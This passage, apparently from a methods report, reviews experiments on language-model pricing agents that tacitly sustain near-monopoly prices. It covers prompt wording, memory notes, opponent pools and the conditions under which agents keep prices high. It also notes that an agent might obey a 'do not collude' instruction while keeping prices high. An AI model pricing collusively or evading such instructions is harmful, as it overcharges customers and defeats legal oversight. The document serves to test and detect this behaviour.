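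Models of this kind can still be useful. Björnerstedt compared a simulated merger between painkiller suppliers in Sweden with the real one, after which prices rose by 42 per cent, roughly as the model had predicted. However, the model wrongly predicted that the smaller firm would raise its price more than the larger one. A market test should probably run the agent in several markets that cover the plausible range of costs and demand, each with its own benchmark. An agent that reaches the monopoly price in all of them is a concern, whichever market is closest to reality.

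The benchmark for firms with large catalogues needs a different demand model. Under simple logit demand, a firm maximises profit by adding the same amount to the cost of every product it sells, but few shops price this way. Morrow and Skerlos doubt that Nash prices adequately describe how firms price many products at once.

A more theoretical objection is that the Nash price comes from a one-period market, while the agents meet repeatedly, which adds equilibria. In the market used in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), two firms set whole-number prices and customers buy from the cheaper one. In a single period, the Nash prices are 0, 1 and 2. When the firms meet repeatedly, the threat of a price war makes 3 and 4 equilibria as well, so it may seem arbitrary to call only the lower prices competitive.

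Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, point out that the theory of repeated games shows which outcomes firms can sustain, not which one they will reach. The Nash price can serve as a benchmark without predicting the outcome, because it is the price firms would charge if none of them expected today's price to affect what rivals do tomorrow. Any equilibrium above that level relies on such expectations, and a test for tacit collusion looks for those expectations. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) likewise defines competitive pricing by the one-period equilibrium.

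The benchmark is also very strict when products are nearly identical. As μ approaches zero, customers choose on price alone and the Nash price approaches cost. In the four-shop market, the Nash price falls to about 1.07 when μ is 0.05 and 1.01 when μ is 0.01, while the monopoly price stays near 2. At the limit, competing firms earn nothing, so any margin counts as supracompetitive, and a real firm charging the benchmark price couldn't pay its rent.

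This is mainly a reason to choose a realistic value of μ. Customers see few sellers as interchangeable, and when products differ somewhat, the Nash price is above cost. A tester who wants identical products can restrict prices to fixed steps, which allows a small margin even under competition, and choose another scale for the index. Bichler and colleagues, for example, use an index that is 0 at cost and 1 at the highest allowed price, so its values aren't comparable with those of the price index.

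A market with identical products is also a demanding test of whether agents will keep prices high, because an agent that undercuts the others even slightly wins every customer. Most of the conventional learning programs that Bichler and colleagues tested in such a market ended up pricing close to cost, but language-model agents set up like those of Fish and colleagues kept prices high.

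## The agent under test: model, instructions and settings

Two shops can use the same language model and get agents that price very differently. Each shop writes its own instructions and decides which past prices and sales the model receives and how often it sets a price. Each also chooses settings such as temperature, which controls how much the model's answers vary at random. A tester who runs GPT-5 through a simulated market tests it with one set of these choices. A model that fails with one set may pass with another, so a test result applies to the whole configuration rather than to the model alone.

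### One model, two prompts

In their main experiment, Fish and colleagues used the same model throughout and changed a few lines of the prompt. In December 2023 and January 2024, they ran pairs of GPT-4 agents in the standard two-firm market, where the Nash price is 1.473 and the monopoly price is 1.925. They chose GPT-4 because, of the models they tried, it had done best at finding a good price with no competitor present.

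Both prompts made long-run profit the agent's top priority, but their endings differed. The profit prompt (P1 in the paper) told the agent to explore many pricing strategies but avoid actions that would undermine profitability. The undercutting prompt (P2) also encouraged risky or aggressive experiments and said that pricing below the competitor usually leads to more sales. It told the agent to settle on a strategy only once it was confident that no other would earn more. Each prompt had 21 runs.

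With the undercutting prompt, the average price over the last 50 periods was 1.689, a price index of 0.48. Each firm earned 28.6 per period, compared with 22.3 at the Nash price and 33.8 at the monopoly price, which gives a collusion index of 0.55. The profit prompt led to substantially higher prices, in some runs above the monopoly price, and to profits close to the monopoly level. If the prompts made no difference, a price gap this large would occur in fewer than one in 100,000 experiments.

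The undercutting prompt contained a useful fact about demand, but agents with the profit prompt had that fact too. When Fish and colleagues asked them whether a price below the competitor's usually sells more, they consistently answered yes. The prompt therefore affected how much the agents used the fact. The experiment can't identify which phrase mattered, because the two prompts' endings differ in several ways.

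The effect of a phrase is also hard to predict from its meaning. In 2025, Fish and colleagues rewrote the undercutting prompt to tell the agent to always prefer earlier profit to later profit, which in theory should make collusion harder. Over 12 runs, the average price was 1.685, practically the same as before, and the agents were 1.7 times as likely to discuss price wars in their notes. Fish and colleagues speculate that mentioning the future, even to play it down, made the model write more about it.

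### The agent's own notes

Fish and colleagues also tested how much the notes in an agent's prompt affect its prices. In a procedure they call implantation, they rewound each of the 42 runs to the start of an early period, replaced one agent's notes with a single sentence, and had it set that period's price again. Three of the sentences, taken from other runs, advised against steep or constant price cuts because of the risk of a price war. Testing these three on both agents in all 42 runs, from 12 starting points (periods 2 to 13), produced 3,024 new prices, which averaged 0.039 higher than the originals.

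They then implanted four sentences that recommended undercutting the competitor, and prices fell by 0.038 on average. Both changes are between 4 and 5 per cent of the monopoly markup, which is 0.925 over a cost of 1.

Implanting the sentence also erased the agent's earlier notes, which alone could have changed the price. But the agents lost their notes in both versions and prices moved in opposite directions, so the content of the sentence must have mattered. The effects are small, though they come from one sentence and cover only the next price. Fish and colleagues didn't follow the altered runs to see whether the rival responded.

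The effect also depended on the original prompt. Warnings about price wars raised prices by 0.058 among agents with the undercutting prompt but only 0.020 among those with the profit prompt. Advice to undercut lowered prices by 0.050 with the profit prompt and 0.025 with the undercutting prompt. Each type of sentence had a smaller effect when the prompt already pushed prices in the same direction. The profit prompt seems to have made agents wary of price cuts even when their notes didn't mention a price war. Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the notes contained the phrase "price war" or "pricing war", so a tester who searched for it would have found few matches even though prices were close to the monopoly price.

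In a market test, an agent with empty notes and an agent with three months of notes are different candidates. If a firm plans to launch an agent with notes from a trial, the tester should start some runs from those notes.

### The same wording in other models

Fish and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 with the profit prompt and a high reasoning setting two months after OpenAI released the model in December 2025. Over 21 runs, the average price was 1.79 (a price index of 0.70) and the median was 1.72 (0.55). Average profit was 27.2, for a collusion index of only 0.43. If both firms had charged 1.79 throughout, each would have earned about 32.5, so prices must have varied a good deal between runs or between the two firms. Prices above the competitive level therefore persisted after two years of progress in language models. Fish and colleagues didn't repeat the undercutting prompt, so their test doesn't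 show whether GPT-5.2 is as sensitive to wording as GPT-4 was.

Garra ran both prompts on DeepSeek-V3.1, again with 21 runs each. With the profit prompt, 76 per cent of runs ended above the Nash price, though only about 5 per cent ended above the monopoly price. With the undercutting prompt, the average price was below the Nash price, though 29 per cent of runs ended above it. A tester who failed any agent whose average price was above the Nash price would fail GPT-4 with either prompt, but would fail DeepSeek-V3.1 only with the profit prompt.

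Lee and Park tested the effect of a single sentence by giving nine models a prompt about maximising long-run profit, with and without a reminder that a lower price may attract customers from the competitor. In the two-firm market, all nine models had a lower average index with the reminder, but the size of the drop varied greatly.

Lee and Park's published figures for two firms need a correction. They take the Nash and monopoly profits per firm to be 0.183 and 0.316, but in the market they describe, these are 0.223 and 0.338. Their scale should put Nash profit at 0 and monopoly profit at 1, but the true values score about 0.30 and 1.16. The highest score for any single period, 1.161, recurs across several models, although no score should exceed 1 because average profit can't exceed the monopoly level. The table gives their figures for three models on both their scale and the correct one.

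| Collusion index across all periods, two firms | Published: profit wording | Published: with reminder | Corrected: profit wording | Corrected: with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, median | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.06 |
| GPT-5, upper quartile | 1.02 | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, median | 1.14 | 1.05 | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, median | 1.08 | 0.03 | 0.90 | −0.31 |

The correction matters most for GPT-5. By the published figures, GPT-5 was still well above the competitive level with the reminder, but in a typical period it was close to that level. Without the reminder, a quarter of its periods were at 0.84 or higher. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed near monopoly profit with both prompts, and Claude Haiku 4.5 went from near-monopoly profit to less than the Nash profit.

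The samples are small, with five runs per prompt for GPT-5 and three for the Claude models, and the many periods within a run aren't independent. With three firms, the reminder seemed to have the opposite effect on Haiku, whose average index rose from 0.02 to 0.35. That may well be chance, but it is a reason not to assume that competitive wording is always safe.

The model matters too. A developer who found that Sonnet 4.5 priced near the monopoly level with every reasonable prompt could fairly warn all its customers. But low prices from Haiku with the reminder are almost no evidence of how it would price for a shop that leaves the reminder out. Testing a model with a few prompts can therefore give grounds for concern about the model, but it can't rule out problems in the agents that customers will build with it.

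### Telling the agent not to collude

Like a reminder about sales, a direct instruction not to collude can lower prices. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) tested such an instruction on pairs of GPT-5-mini agents in the standard two-firm market. Without it, agents that were meant to value future profit charged 2.312 on average, well above the monopoly price. With the instruction, which didn't explain how to avoid collusion, the average price was 1.044, just above the unit cost of 1. Each condition had five runs.

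The effect was large, but it wasn't really a return to competition. At 1.044, each firm earns about 0.022 per period, a tenth of what it would earn at the Nash price. If one firm alone had raised its price to 1.33, it would have earned about 0.078, more than three times as much. The agents were no longer doing the job their owners wanted, and a real firm would soon notice the missing profit and delete the instruction. Keppo and colleagues doubt that firms have a reason to add such an instruction or that authorities could check for it.

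GPT-5-mini may be prone to extremes. When Keppo and colleagues had both GPT-5-mini agents care only about the current period, without any instruction about collusion, the average price was 1.046, almost the same as with the instruction. DeepSeek-R1, the model in their main experiments, charged 1.472 under the same conditions, almost exactly the Nash price. One guess is that GPT-5-mini, once steered towards competition, applies the textbook result for identical goods, which doesn't hold in this market.

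Garra found that a warning in the prompt lowered the prices of DeepSeek-V3.1 agents but left some prices above the Nash price. Subtracting the expected damages for overcharging from the agents' profits worked better. Prices with the profit prompt then came close to the Nash price, and the gap between the two prompts was no longer statistically significant.

Several differences between the experiments could explain why one instruction had such a large effect and the other a modest one.

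- **The model.** GPT-5-mini also reacted more strongly than DeepSeek-R1 to being patient or impatient, so it may react more strongly to any instruction.
- **The rest of the prompt.** Garra used the prompts from Fish and colleagues, and the profit prompt forbids actions that undermine profitability. An agent could read a price cut as such an action, which would set the warning against another instruction. Keppo and colleagues asked for discounted profit and had no such clause in their description of the prompt.
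- **The room to fall.** Garra's agents were much closer to the Nash price before the warning, so even a perfect instruction would have had less to remove.
- **What the instruction forbids.** As with the merchant's question to ChatGPT, an agent may take "collusion" to mean an agreement, and could then obey the instruction while keeping its price high. An instruction to price independently, or a warning about high prices, may lead to different behaviour.

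The model is probably the largest factor, given how GPT-5-mini behaved without any instruction, but the experiments differ in too many ways to be sure. Running both instructions on both models with both base prompts could settle the matter. At 20 runs for each of the eight combinations, that would take 160 runs.

The effect varied even within one study. When one of Keppo and colleagues' two agents couldn't see its rival's past prices, the anti-collusion instruction lowered the average price only to 1.444, which was still above cost. A tester should therefore treat such an instruction like any other part of the prompt and run the agent with and without it. If the agent passes only with the instruction, the result depends on a sentence that anyone with access to the prompt can remove, perhaps while trying to improve profits.

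### What the agent sees and how it answers

Bichler and colleagues changed how the model connects to the market. They used Gemini 3 Flash in their market with two sellers of identical goods. Each unit costs 0.10, and customers will pay up to 0.36.

In one set-up, modelled on Fish and colleagues, the model saw a raw record of the last 100 periods, including the rival's prices, and chose one price every period. In the other, it answered only once every 25 or 50 periods and didn't see the rival's prices. It received a summary of how often it had charged each of 21 allowed prices, and its average sales and profit at each. It returned a probability for each price, and software drew a price from these probabilities every period until the next answer. A firm could have an innocent reason to prefer the second set-up, since every answer costs money. Over 2,000 periods, a model that answers every 25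 periods answers 80 times instead of 2,000.

Customers kept 15 per cent of the total gains from trade when the two agents both had the raw record, and 95 per cent when both had summaries. With summaries, prices fell quickly to near cost.

The selection of the agents explains some of this. Bichler and colleagues screened many configurations before the main experiment, and they chose the 25-period version partly because it was close to the one-period equilibrium when it played against itself. Its low prices in a market of its own copies are therefore less surprising. But they chose the 50-period version for its high profits and prices, after dropping the configurations that learned worst, and its prices also ended up near cost. That version used the same profit-oriented prompt as the agents with the raw record, so the wording of the goal can't explain the difference between them.

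To find out what does, they returned to the standard two-firm market and changed one feature at a time. Prices stayed at about the monopoly level when the model returned probabilities instead of a single price. Hiding the rival's prices roughly halved the price index, as did replacing the raw record with a summary. Doing both lowered it further, and the full 50-period set-up brought it to 0.13. Merely shortening the raw record didn't lower prices. The exact sizes of the effects are uncertain, because each variant had five runs and the results for the information changes varied widely, but what the model saw clearly mattered more than the form of its answer.

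A summary might make high prices harder to reach, and the kettle shops from earlier illustrate one possible reason. Suppose both shops are pricing low and earning 2 a week. Alder tries the high price and earns 1 a week for two weeks while Birch stays low, then 4 in the third week, when Birch follows. The raw record shows that the high price earned more than the low price as soon as Birch followed. A summary shows only that the high price earned 2 a week on average, the same as the low price, so Alder has little reason to continue. In most cases, Alder would have given up before Birch followed. The real summaries also included a trend, so they left out less than the one in this example.

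The agents' notes fit this account. Agents discussed the rival, for example how to avoid a price war, in 96 to 99 per cent of their notes when they had raw records and could see rival prices. They did so in only 3 to 6 per cent when they had summaries and could not see rival prices, and the rest of those notes were mostly about which prices had earned well.

Hiding rival prices doesn't reliably keep prices down. In one run, an agent given summaries but not its rival's prices competed against an agent given the raw record. The first agent learned from its own sales that high prices still worked, and market prices stayed well above cost. Bichler and colleagues warn against assuming that either using summaries or hiding rival prices is competitive in itself.

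The reasoning setting, which controls how much a model works through a problem before it answers, may also matter. In the same study, two agents using GPT-5.6 Terra without reasoning charged the highest possible price in almost every period and split the profit equally. With medium reasoning, prices were still high, but one agent took 96 per cent of the profit. Each setting was run only once, and the temperature had to change along with the reasoning setting, so these results are a reason to record the setting but only weak evidence of its effect.

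### Choosing the prompts

A tester should begin by writing down the full configuration:

- the exact model version and its temperature and reasoning settings
- the complete prompt, including any instruction about competition law
- the format and length of the price history, and whether it includes rivals' prices
- the memory and its starting contents
- the tools the agent can use, such as web search
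- how often the agent sets a price, and any rule that turns its answer into the final price

Bichler and colleagues recommend logging much of this for agents in use, along with each time a person overrides the agent's price. The log lets someone check later that the agent setting prices is the one that passed the test.

Testing one prompt isn't enough, even when the deployer has already chosen it. Jain and Kiran (2025), in *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?*, propose that firms run "linguistic stress tests", simulations with many versions of a prompt, before they launch a pricing agent. They had two Gemini agents choose how much of two products to make, in one ten-round market for each of two prompts. The agents divided the products between them after two rounds when the prompt used neutral language about efficiency, and partly did so after five when it used aggressive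 language about beating the competitor. Two short runs can't rule out chance, but the larger experiments with GPT-4 and GPT-5 support the proposal.

The set of prompts should include both paraphrases of the deployer's prompt and plausible alternatives to it. Paraphrases show whether a pass depends on particular wording. Alternatives change the emphasis in ways that a manager might, such as telling the agent to protect margins, grow market share, clear old stock or keep prices stable for regular customers. A deployer needs mostly paraphrases, plus the changes it expects to make, while a developer needs a much wider range because it doesn't know what its customers will write.

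Firms are more likely to keep using some prompts than others. In Fish and colleagues' experiment, pairs of agents with the profit prompt earned more than pairs with the undercutting prompt. If competing firms all keep revising their prompts in response to their profits, they may unintentionally drift towards wording that keeps prices high. This drift isn't certain, because when an agent with each prompt competed in the same market, the one with the undercutting prompt earned more. But a tester should include prompts that a firm would arrive at by tuning for profit, and can give less weight to a prompt that yields a tenth of the competitive profit.

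The number of prompts a tester needs depends on how rare the dangerous ones are. If one plausible prompt in ten leads to high prices, a random sample of 10 prompts has about a 35 per cent chance (0.9¹⁰) of missing all of them. With 30 prompts, the chance falls to about 4 per cent. These figures assume the tester draws prompts at random from those firms would actually use. Thirty versions written by one person in one sitting may be so similar that they cover no more than a smaller random sample would.

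### The worst case and the average

Suppose a developer tests ten prompts. Nine give a collusion index of 0.05 and one gives 0.80. If a group of shops uses the tenth prompt, their customers will pay close to the monopoly price, even though the average index of 0.125 sounds acceptable. A report should therefore give the average, the worst result and the prompt that produced the worst result.

The worst result among several prompts is partly due to chance, so it tends to overstate that prompt's true index. Suppose all ten prompts have a true index of 0.20, and results vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.2. (In Lee and Park's two-firm markets, the standard deviation between runs ranged from 0.02 to 0.48 on their scale.) The highest of the ten averages will be about 0.34 with five runs per prompt, and about 0.27 with 20.

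The remedy is to test in two stages. The tester first runs every prompt a few times, then runs the two or three worst prompts again, say 20 times each. Only these fresh runs count towards the reported worst case. A high index will mostly disappear in them if it was bad luck, but if it was real, the tester now has a good estimate of it and the developer knows which wording to warn customers about.

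Testing many prompts need not be expensive. Ten prompts, each with 20 runs of 300 periods and two agents, require 120,000 answers from the model. Fish and colleagues' main experiment took 25,200. Garra's whole study, including the tests of regulation, cost about $100 with a cheap model. The most capable models cost much more, however, and the combinations of prompt, memory and history format soon become too many to test. It makes sense to vary the prompts first, keeping the deployer's actual settings, and then to change one setting at a time using the prompts that gave the worst results.

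### When a changed agent needs a new test

Firms often revise prompts, and a developer may update a model or withdraw an old version. If every small edit required a full test, firms would probably stop reporting them. The experiments give a rough idea of which changes need a full test.

| Change | Evidence that it can affect prices | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| New goal or emphasis in the prompt | Large effects in Fish and colleagues, Garra and Lee and Park | Full test |
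| New model or model version | With the same set-up, patient pairs in Keppo and colleagues priced 22 per cent above the Nash price with DeepSeek-R1 and 57 per cent above with GPT-5-mini | Full test |
| Access to rivals' prices, or a new history format | Each change roughly halved the price index in Bichler and colleagues | Full test |
| Notes carried over from earlier use | Small effects on the next price from one implanted sentence | Extra runs that start from those notes |
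| New tool | No direct experiment | Full test if the tool reveals rivals' prices or lets agents communicate; otherwise a short comparison |
| Reasoning setting or temperature | Single runs only | Short comparison |
| Spelling or layout of the prompt | No direct experiment | None if the paraphrases all gave similar results |

An agent's tools deserve attention despite the lack of experiments on them. An agent that passed without seeing rivals' prices may gain a web search tool in a routine update. It can then look up those prices, so the deployed agent no longer matches the tested configuration, even though its prompt is the same.

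A short comparison runs the old and new versions in the same market with the prompts that gave the worst results, and it can detect only fairly large changes. If the index has a standard deviation of 0.2 between runs, 20 runs of each version give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true change of about 0.18. With five runs of each, the change would have to be about 0.35 to have the same chance of detection. Finding no significant difference after five runs therefore does not show that the update is harmless, and a deployer whose agent passed narrowly should do more runs or repeat the full test.

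Deployers could avoid some retesting by having a range of settings approved at the start. A shop that expects to shift its emphasis between margins and market share could test both extremes and several points between them, then move freely within that range. The model version should stay fixed for as long as the developer allows. When the developer announces that it will withdraw the version, the shop can test the replacement while the old agent is still setting prices.

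## The opponents in the test market

In Lee's simulated market, four firms using the same DeepSeek model reached a collusion index of 0.24. When two of the four used a Gemini model instead, the two remaining DeepSeek firms reached 0.87, although only their rivals had changed. A tester therefore has to choose the opponent pool as carefully as the candidate's own settings.

### Five kinds of opponent

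| Opponent | What it can reveal | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the candidate | Whether firms that buy the same tool end up with high prices | How the candidate treats a rival that prices differently |
| Other vendors' models | Whether the candidate raises, follows or undercuts other agents' prices | How it will treat the models that replace them |
| Learning algorithms | Whether the candidate's behaviour can train a rival to keep prices high | The final outcome, if the learner is still experimenting when the run ends |
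| Fixed rules | How the candidate responds to one known pattern | Anything that depends on the rival changing its strategy |
| People | Whether high prices survive mistakes, impatience and spite | Rare or slow developments, because people can play only a few short runs |

Most experiments test an agent against copies of itself, which are easy to set up and realistic where rivals buy the same tool. But some agents collude far better with copies of themselves than with other opponents. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* describes a Q-learning agent that finished training before it played against people in a laboratory. It charges the monopoly price of 4 as long as both firms did so in the previous period. After a price cut it charges 1, and it returns to 4 once both firms have charged 1. Two copies earn 120 each per period. When one participant let the agent set prices and the other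 set prices by hand, the agent earned 57 on average and the person earned 95.

Many of these people had found a two-period cycle. In the first period they charged 3 while the agent charged 4, which won them every customer and a profit of 180. In the next, both charged 1 and earned 30 each, which reset the agent to 4. The cycle earns the person 105 per period on average, less than the 120 from staying at 4, but it leaves the agent with only 15. The paper attributes the cycle to a wish to beat the opponent, since the participants had practised against the agent and knew that cooperating paid better. If the agent had been tested only against copies of itself, the tester would have seen a perfect cartel and missed how easily people disrupt it. Testing with people is slow and expensive, but a tester who knows about the cycle can program it as a fixed rule.

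Even a very simple rule can be an informative opponent. Bichler and colleagues ran a language-model agent against a rule that raises its price one step after any sale and lowers it one step after a period without sales. From the third period, the agent matched the rule's price. Equal prices split the customers, so the rule made a sale every period and kept raising its price. Both firms reached the highest allowed price in period 21. This was a single run, but it shows how a rule with no strategy can end up in a market with monopoly prices.

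Undercutting is the obvious rule to include, but alone it would poorly represent the range of rules that sellers use. Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues (2026), in *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes*, had 966 people design pricing rules on a dashboard modelled on commercial repricing tools. About 35 per cent of the rules designed without advice undercut the rival or the seller's own last price. Another 8 per cent were versions of tit-for-tat, which mostly match the rival, and the rest were a mixture.

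Learning algorithms need more preparation as opponents. Bichler and colleagues tested an agent that responded every 25 periods. When it faced a copy of itself, customers kept 95 per cent of the gains from trade. When it faced one of four learning algorithms, they kept only 72 to 84 per cent. The agent mostly undercut its rival and took about 71 per cent of the two firms' profit, but prices stayed up because the learners were still experimenting. The runs lasted 2,000 periods, while such algorithms needed between 100,000 and 10 million periods to settle when they played each other.

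A tester can avoid this problem by training the learner first. Keppo and colleagues trained pairs of Q-learning agents until their preferred price in every situation had stayed the same for 100,000 periods, and only then introduced a language model. The tester should also check how the learner prices without the candidate. Bichler and colleagues found that an algorithm called UCB stayed near the highest allowed price against its own copy, so a tester would learn little about the candidate from a high price in a market with UCB.

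### Four models in eleven markets

The most systematic evidence on mixed markets comes from an experiment Lee ran in September 2026. Lee took the cheapest model from each of four vendors (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash) and set reasoning to the lowest level available. Every agent received the same prompt, a shortened version of Fish and colleagues' profit prompt, along with the history of the last 20 periods. The market was the standard four-firm one, with a Nash price of 1.331 and a monopoly price of 2.054.

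Lee tried 11 compositions: four markets where every firm used the same model, six where two firms used one model and two used another, and one with all four models. Each composition had 20 runs of 200 periods. The table gives results for the last 50 periods. A run is considered settled if prices changed in at most five of those 50.

| Composition | Average index of the homogeneous markets | Actual collusion index | Average price | Settled runs (of 20) |
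|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 |
| Four Gemini | | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 |
| Four GPT | | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 |
| Gemini and Claude | 0.76 | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.48 | 0.73 | 1.82 | 14 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.52 | 0.33 | 1.56 | 16 |
| Gemini and GPT | 0.29 | 0.35 | 2.06 | 1 |
| Claude and GPT | 0.32 | −0.04 | 1.55 | 3 |
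| GPT and DeepSeek | 0.04 | −0.11 | 1.55 | 2 |
| One of each | 0.40 | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 |

In GPT's own market, prices drifted to between 2.8 and 3.2 in 14 of the 20 runs, well above the monopoly price, and fell below cost in two. Customers were worse off on average than under a cartel, so GPT's negative index in this market doesn't mean that it competed. The agents' notes contained no calculation of profit, only a rule to stay close to the other firms, so prices followed whichever firm had moved last.

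Lee concludes that the tendency to collude is a property of the model. The differences between models are large, but the claim is too strong for an experiment with one prompt. Lee and Park also tested Claude Haiku 4.5 with a prompt about long-run profit, and in their three-firm market its average index was only 0.02.

The mixed markets are harder to explain. Gemini raised the index in all three of its two-model markets, though barely with GPT, and Claude lowered it when its partner was DeepSeek or GPT. Lee attributes this to the models' opening prices and when they stop changing them. In every run, every Gemini firm opened at 3.00 and every Claude firm at 2.50. Prices then fell for about 30 periods, after which both models almost stopped changing them. A market with Gemini starts from a higher price, so it tends to stop at a higher one. However, a single Gemini firm among four different models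 didn't reliably keep prices high, and half of those runs ended near the Nash price.

GPT also kept other models' prices from settling. Prices settled in 102 of 120 runs without GPT and in 11 of 100 runs with it. Gemini's prices settled in 19 of 20 runs on its own but in only 1 of 20 when GPT ran half the firms. GPT kept moving a little towards its rivals' prices and they responded, so prices kept changing. The result then depends on which periods the tester measures. The index for the market with all four models was 0.02 over the last 50 periods and 0.15 over the last 100.

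These effects of mixing are less certain than they look in the table. Lee compared each of seven mixed markets with the average of its homogeneous counterparts. Even if mixing had no effect, seven tests at the 5 per cent level would have about a 30 per cent chance of producing at least one false positive. After correction for this, none of the seven effects is significant on Lee's main test. On a second test, which compares the ranks of the runs, the effect remains significant in the all-model market and, by the published figures, also in the market that mixes Gemini with Claude.

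Lee also collected the runs in two batches on consecutive days. The index for Gemini with GPT was 0.05 in the first ten runs and 0.65 in the next ten, so the two batches taken separately would have supported opposite conclusions about that pair. The all-model market gave nearly the same result in both batches.

### The model that raises prices earns less

In the market with Gemini and DeepSeek, the Gemini firms charged 1.85 on average and the DeepSeek firms 1.79. At those prices, the demand formula gives each Gemini firm 19.6 per cent of customers and a profit of 0.167, and each DeepSeek firm 25.0 per cent and a profit of 0.197. The DeepSeek firms benefit more than the Gemini firms from the high market price that the Gemini firms maintain.

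Economists call this pattern price leadership. A leader sets a high price, the followers charge slightly less, and the leader is left with fewer customers. The pattern lasts only if the leader keeps its price high after being undercut, and these models mostly did. After period 30, Gemini lowered its price in the period after a new undercut only 22 per cent of the time, and Claude only 18 per cent.

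Across the six two-model markets, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT. GPT charged roughly the same prices as its partners but timed them badly, pricing too high just after they had cut their prices and too low just after they had raised them. Lee reports the same order in the market with all four models, but in the published figures for that market Claude (0.16) is slightly ahead of DeepSeek (0.12).

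Bichler and colleagues saw a similar division between two agents built on the same model, Gemini 3 Flash. In one run, an agent that was given the raw record stayed at the highest allowed price for the last 100 periods. The other, which was given a summary and answered with probabilities, matched that price two thirds of the time and otherwise undercut it by one step. The second agent collected 66 per cent of the profit, and the market price averaged 0.356 against a maximum of 0.36.

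A tester who looked only at the candidate's own profit would misjudge its effect on such a market. The leader appears unsuccessful and the follower appears to compete hard, yet customers pay close to the monopoly price. The test has to record prices across the whole market, even before anyone decides which firm is to blame for them.

### When different agents lower prices

Keppo and colleagues conclude that collusion between language models is fragile when the agents differ, a more hopeful conclusion than Lee's. They started from two identical agents, built on a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and changed one thing at a time. They ran each condition ten times, ending a run when prices had stayed within 5 per cent of each other for 100 periods, or after 1,000 periods.

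| Two-firm market | Final price | Above the Nash price |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 1.80 | 22% |
| One patient agent, one that values only current profit | 1.62 | 10% |
| One agent sees its rival's past prices, the other doesn't | 1.58 | 7% |
| Language model against Q-learning that has stopped learning | 1.51 | 2% |
| Language model against Q-learning that continues to learn | 1.58 | 8% |
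| 32-billion-parameter model against a 14-billion-parameter one | 1.78 | 21% |

The markets with Q-learning never settled. For these markets, the table gives the lower of the two prices in the last period, so the average price was somewhat higher than the table shows. Keppo and colleagues think the Q-learning agent couldn't interpret the language model's attempts to hold prices steady. The language model kept returning to a stable price, then abandoned it when its rival charged less.

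Pairing models of different sizes hardly lowered prices, but the agents took 458 periods to settle, compared with 195 for two identical agents. In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe in detail, the larger model kept its price steady while the smaller one experimented and then followed. Once the smaller model had committed to a price of 1.80 or more, the larger one moved to 1.75, which would bring it about 22 per cent more customers than its rival. Keppo and colleagues call the larger model the leader, but by the end it was charging less and selling more, like Lee's followers.

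Adding sellers also made collusion harder, but the published percentages overstate the effect. Keppo and colleagues measured every market against the two-firm Nash price, even though the Nash price falls as more firms enter. The table recalculates the results using the Nash price for the number of firms in each market.

| Sellers | Final price | Published rise | Nash price for that market | Rise above that price | Price index |
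|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 22% | 1.47 | 22% | 0.73 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 36% | 1.37 | 46% | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.63 | 11% | 1.33 | 23% | 0.42 |
| 5 | 1.51 | 3% | 1.31 | 15% | 0.26 |

Three sellers reached the monopoly price exactly. Five sellers never settled, but even their lowest price in the last period was 15 per cent above the competitive level. Adding firms may not lower prices when the agents are different. In single runs by Bichler and colleagues, three agents with the raw record averaged 0.26 over the last 100 periods, and four held the maximum of 0.36.

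### Does diversity lower prices?

The two experiments' results conflict less than their conclusions. The average index was 0.31 in Lee's mixed markets and 0.40 in the homogeneous ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Lee also cites an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which firms choose quantities instead of prices, and pairs of models from different vendors colluded about as much as pairs of the same model.

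In Keppo and colleagues' experiment, most of the changes did more than make the agents different. An agent that values only current profit sets a competitive price of 1.47 against its own copy. Putting it into a market replaces a collusive firm with a competitive one, so we would expect prices to fall. In the experiment with unequal data, having less information in the market may have been enough alone to lower prices. Keppo and colleagues didn't check this by testing two agents that both lacked the rival's prices. When they changed only the model's size, prices stayed high.

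The effect of diversity therefore seems to depend mainly on which agents it adds. Adding a competitive agent can lower prices, while adding one that starts with a high price and then stops adjusting can raise them. Prices can also fall without becoming competitive. When Keppo and colleagues repeated the two-firm experiments with GPT-5-mini, mixing patient and impatient agents lowered the price from 2.31 to 2.00, still above the monopoly price of 1.925.

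A tester cannot reliably predict a mixed market by running each model against its own copies and averaging the results. The method worked in Keppo and colleagues' main experiment, where the average of the patient and impatient pairs is 1.64 and the mixed pair charged 1.62. With GPT-5-mini, the same calculation gives 1.68, but the mixed pair charged 2.00. In Lee's experiment, Gemini with Claude was more collusive than either model was against its own copies, and the market with all four models had an index of 0.02, while the average predicts 0.40. Averaging the six two-model markets instead gives 0.36, which is only slightly closer.

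Testers can't use results from homogeneous markets to infer how the candidate will behave in a mixed one, or results for pairs to infer how it will behave in a larger mixture. They have to test it in the mixed market they want to know about.

### Choosing and weighting the pool

A natural starting point is to weight each opponent by how often the candidate is likely to meet it. The choice of weights can change the result substantially. Suppose the candidate is Lee's Claude agent, and each test market has either four Claude firms or two Claude firms and two firms using another model. The average index is 0.50 if the four possible partners are equally common, 0.32 if half the partners use GPT and the rest are split equally among the other three models, and 0.64 if half use Gemini instead.

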